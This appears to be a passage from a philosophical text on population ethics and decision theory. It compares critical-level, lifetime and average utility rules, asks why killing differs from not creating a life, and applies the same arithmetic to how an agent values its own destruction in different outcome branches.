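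Subtracting a constant from each lifetime changes the comparison, but subtracting one from each year does not, because both options contain 10,000 years of life. With a critical level of 100 per person, the long lives are worth 90,000 and the two sets of shorter lives are worth 80,000. Averaging over lifetimes also favours the long lives, by 1,000 to 500.

Blackorby and colleagues use lifetime utilities partly because an average over the people alive in a single year would rise whenever someone below it was painlessly killed. If two people have utilities of 10 and 4, killing the second raises the average from 7 to 10. If we average over lifetimes instead, the second person still counts, and an early death lowers their total.

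With a critical level for lifetimes, killing someone is worse than not creating a person with the same welfare ahead only because the level was already subtracted when the existing person was born. If the critical level α is 20, not creating a life worth 50 forgoes 30, but killing someone with 50 still ahead of them loses the full 50. It seems more natural to explain the difference by the plans and interests that death frustrates, which a person who never exists does not have.

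We could express this by giving less weight to people who will exist only if we create them. With a weight of one half, a possible life worth 50 counts for 25, so we would not create it if that meant a loss of 30 to other people. Once the person exists, their life counts for 50, and we would accept the same loss to save it. Because a life counts for more once it begins, the rule has to refer to who exists at the time of the choice, which none of the four population rules does.

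An agent that adds up the utilities of its stages treats its own destruction as a failure to create its remaining stages. Suppose two histories each consist of one stage with utility 3. One ends because the agent has finished its task, and the other ends because a rockfall destroys the agent. Both histories have a total and an average of 3. Whole-history utility can rank the rockfall history lower, for example by subtracting a penalty for an interrupted plan.

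Probability weights similarly distinguish a branch that never exists from one in which the agent is destroyed. If an agent on the safe road never tosses an irrelevant coin, it has one branch worth 20 instead of two branches worth 20 each, but its expected total is still 20 because the single branch has all the probability. If it tosses the coin and is destroyed at once on tails, half of the probability goes to a future worth 0, and its expected total falls to 10. The unweighted branch sum and the value under the survivor-conditional rule are 20 in both cases.
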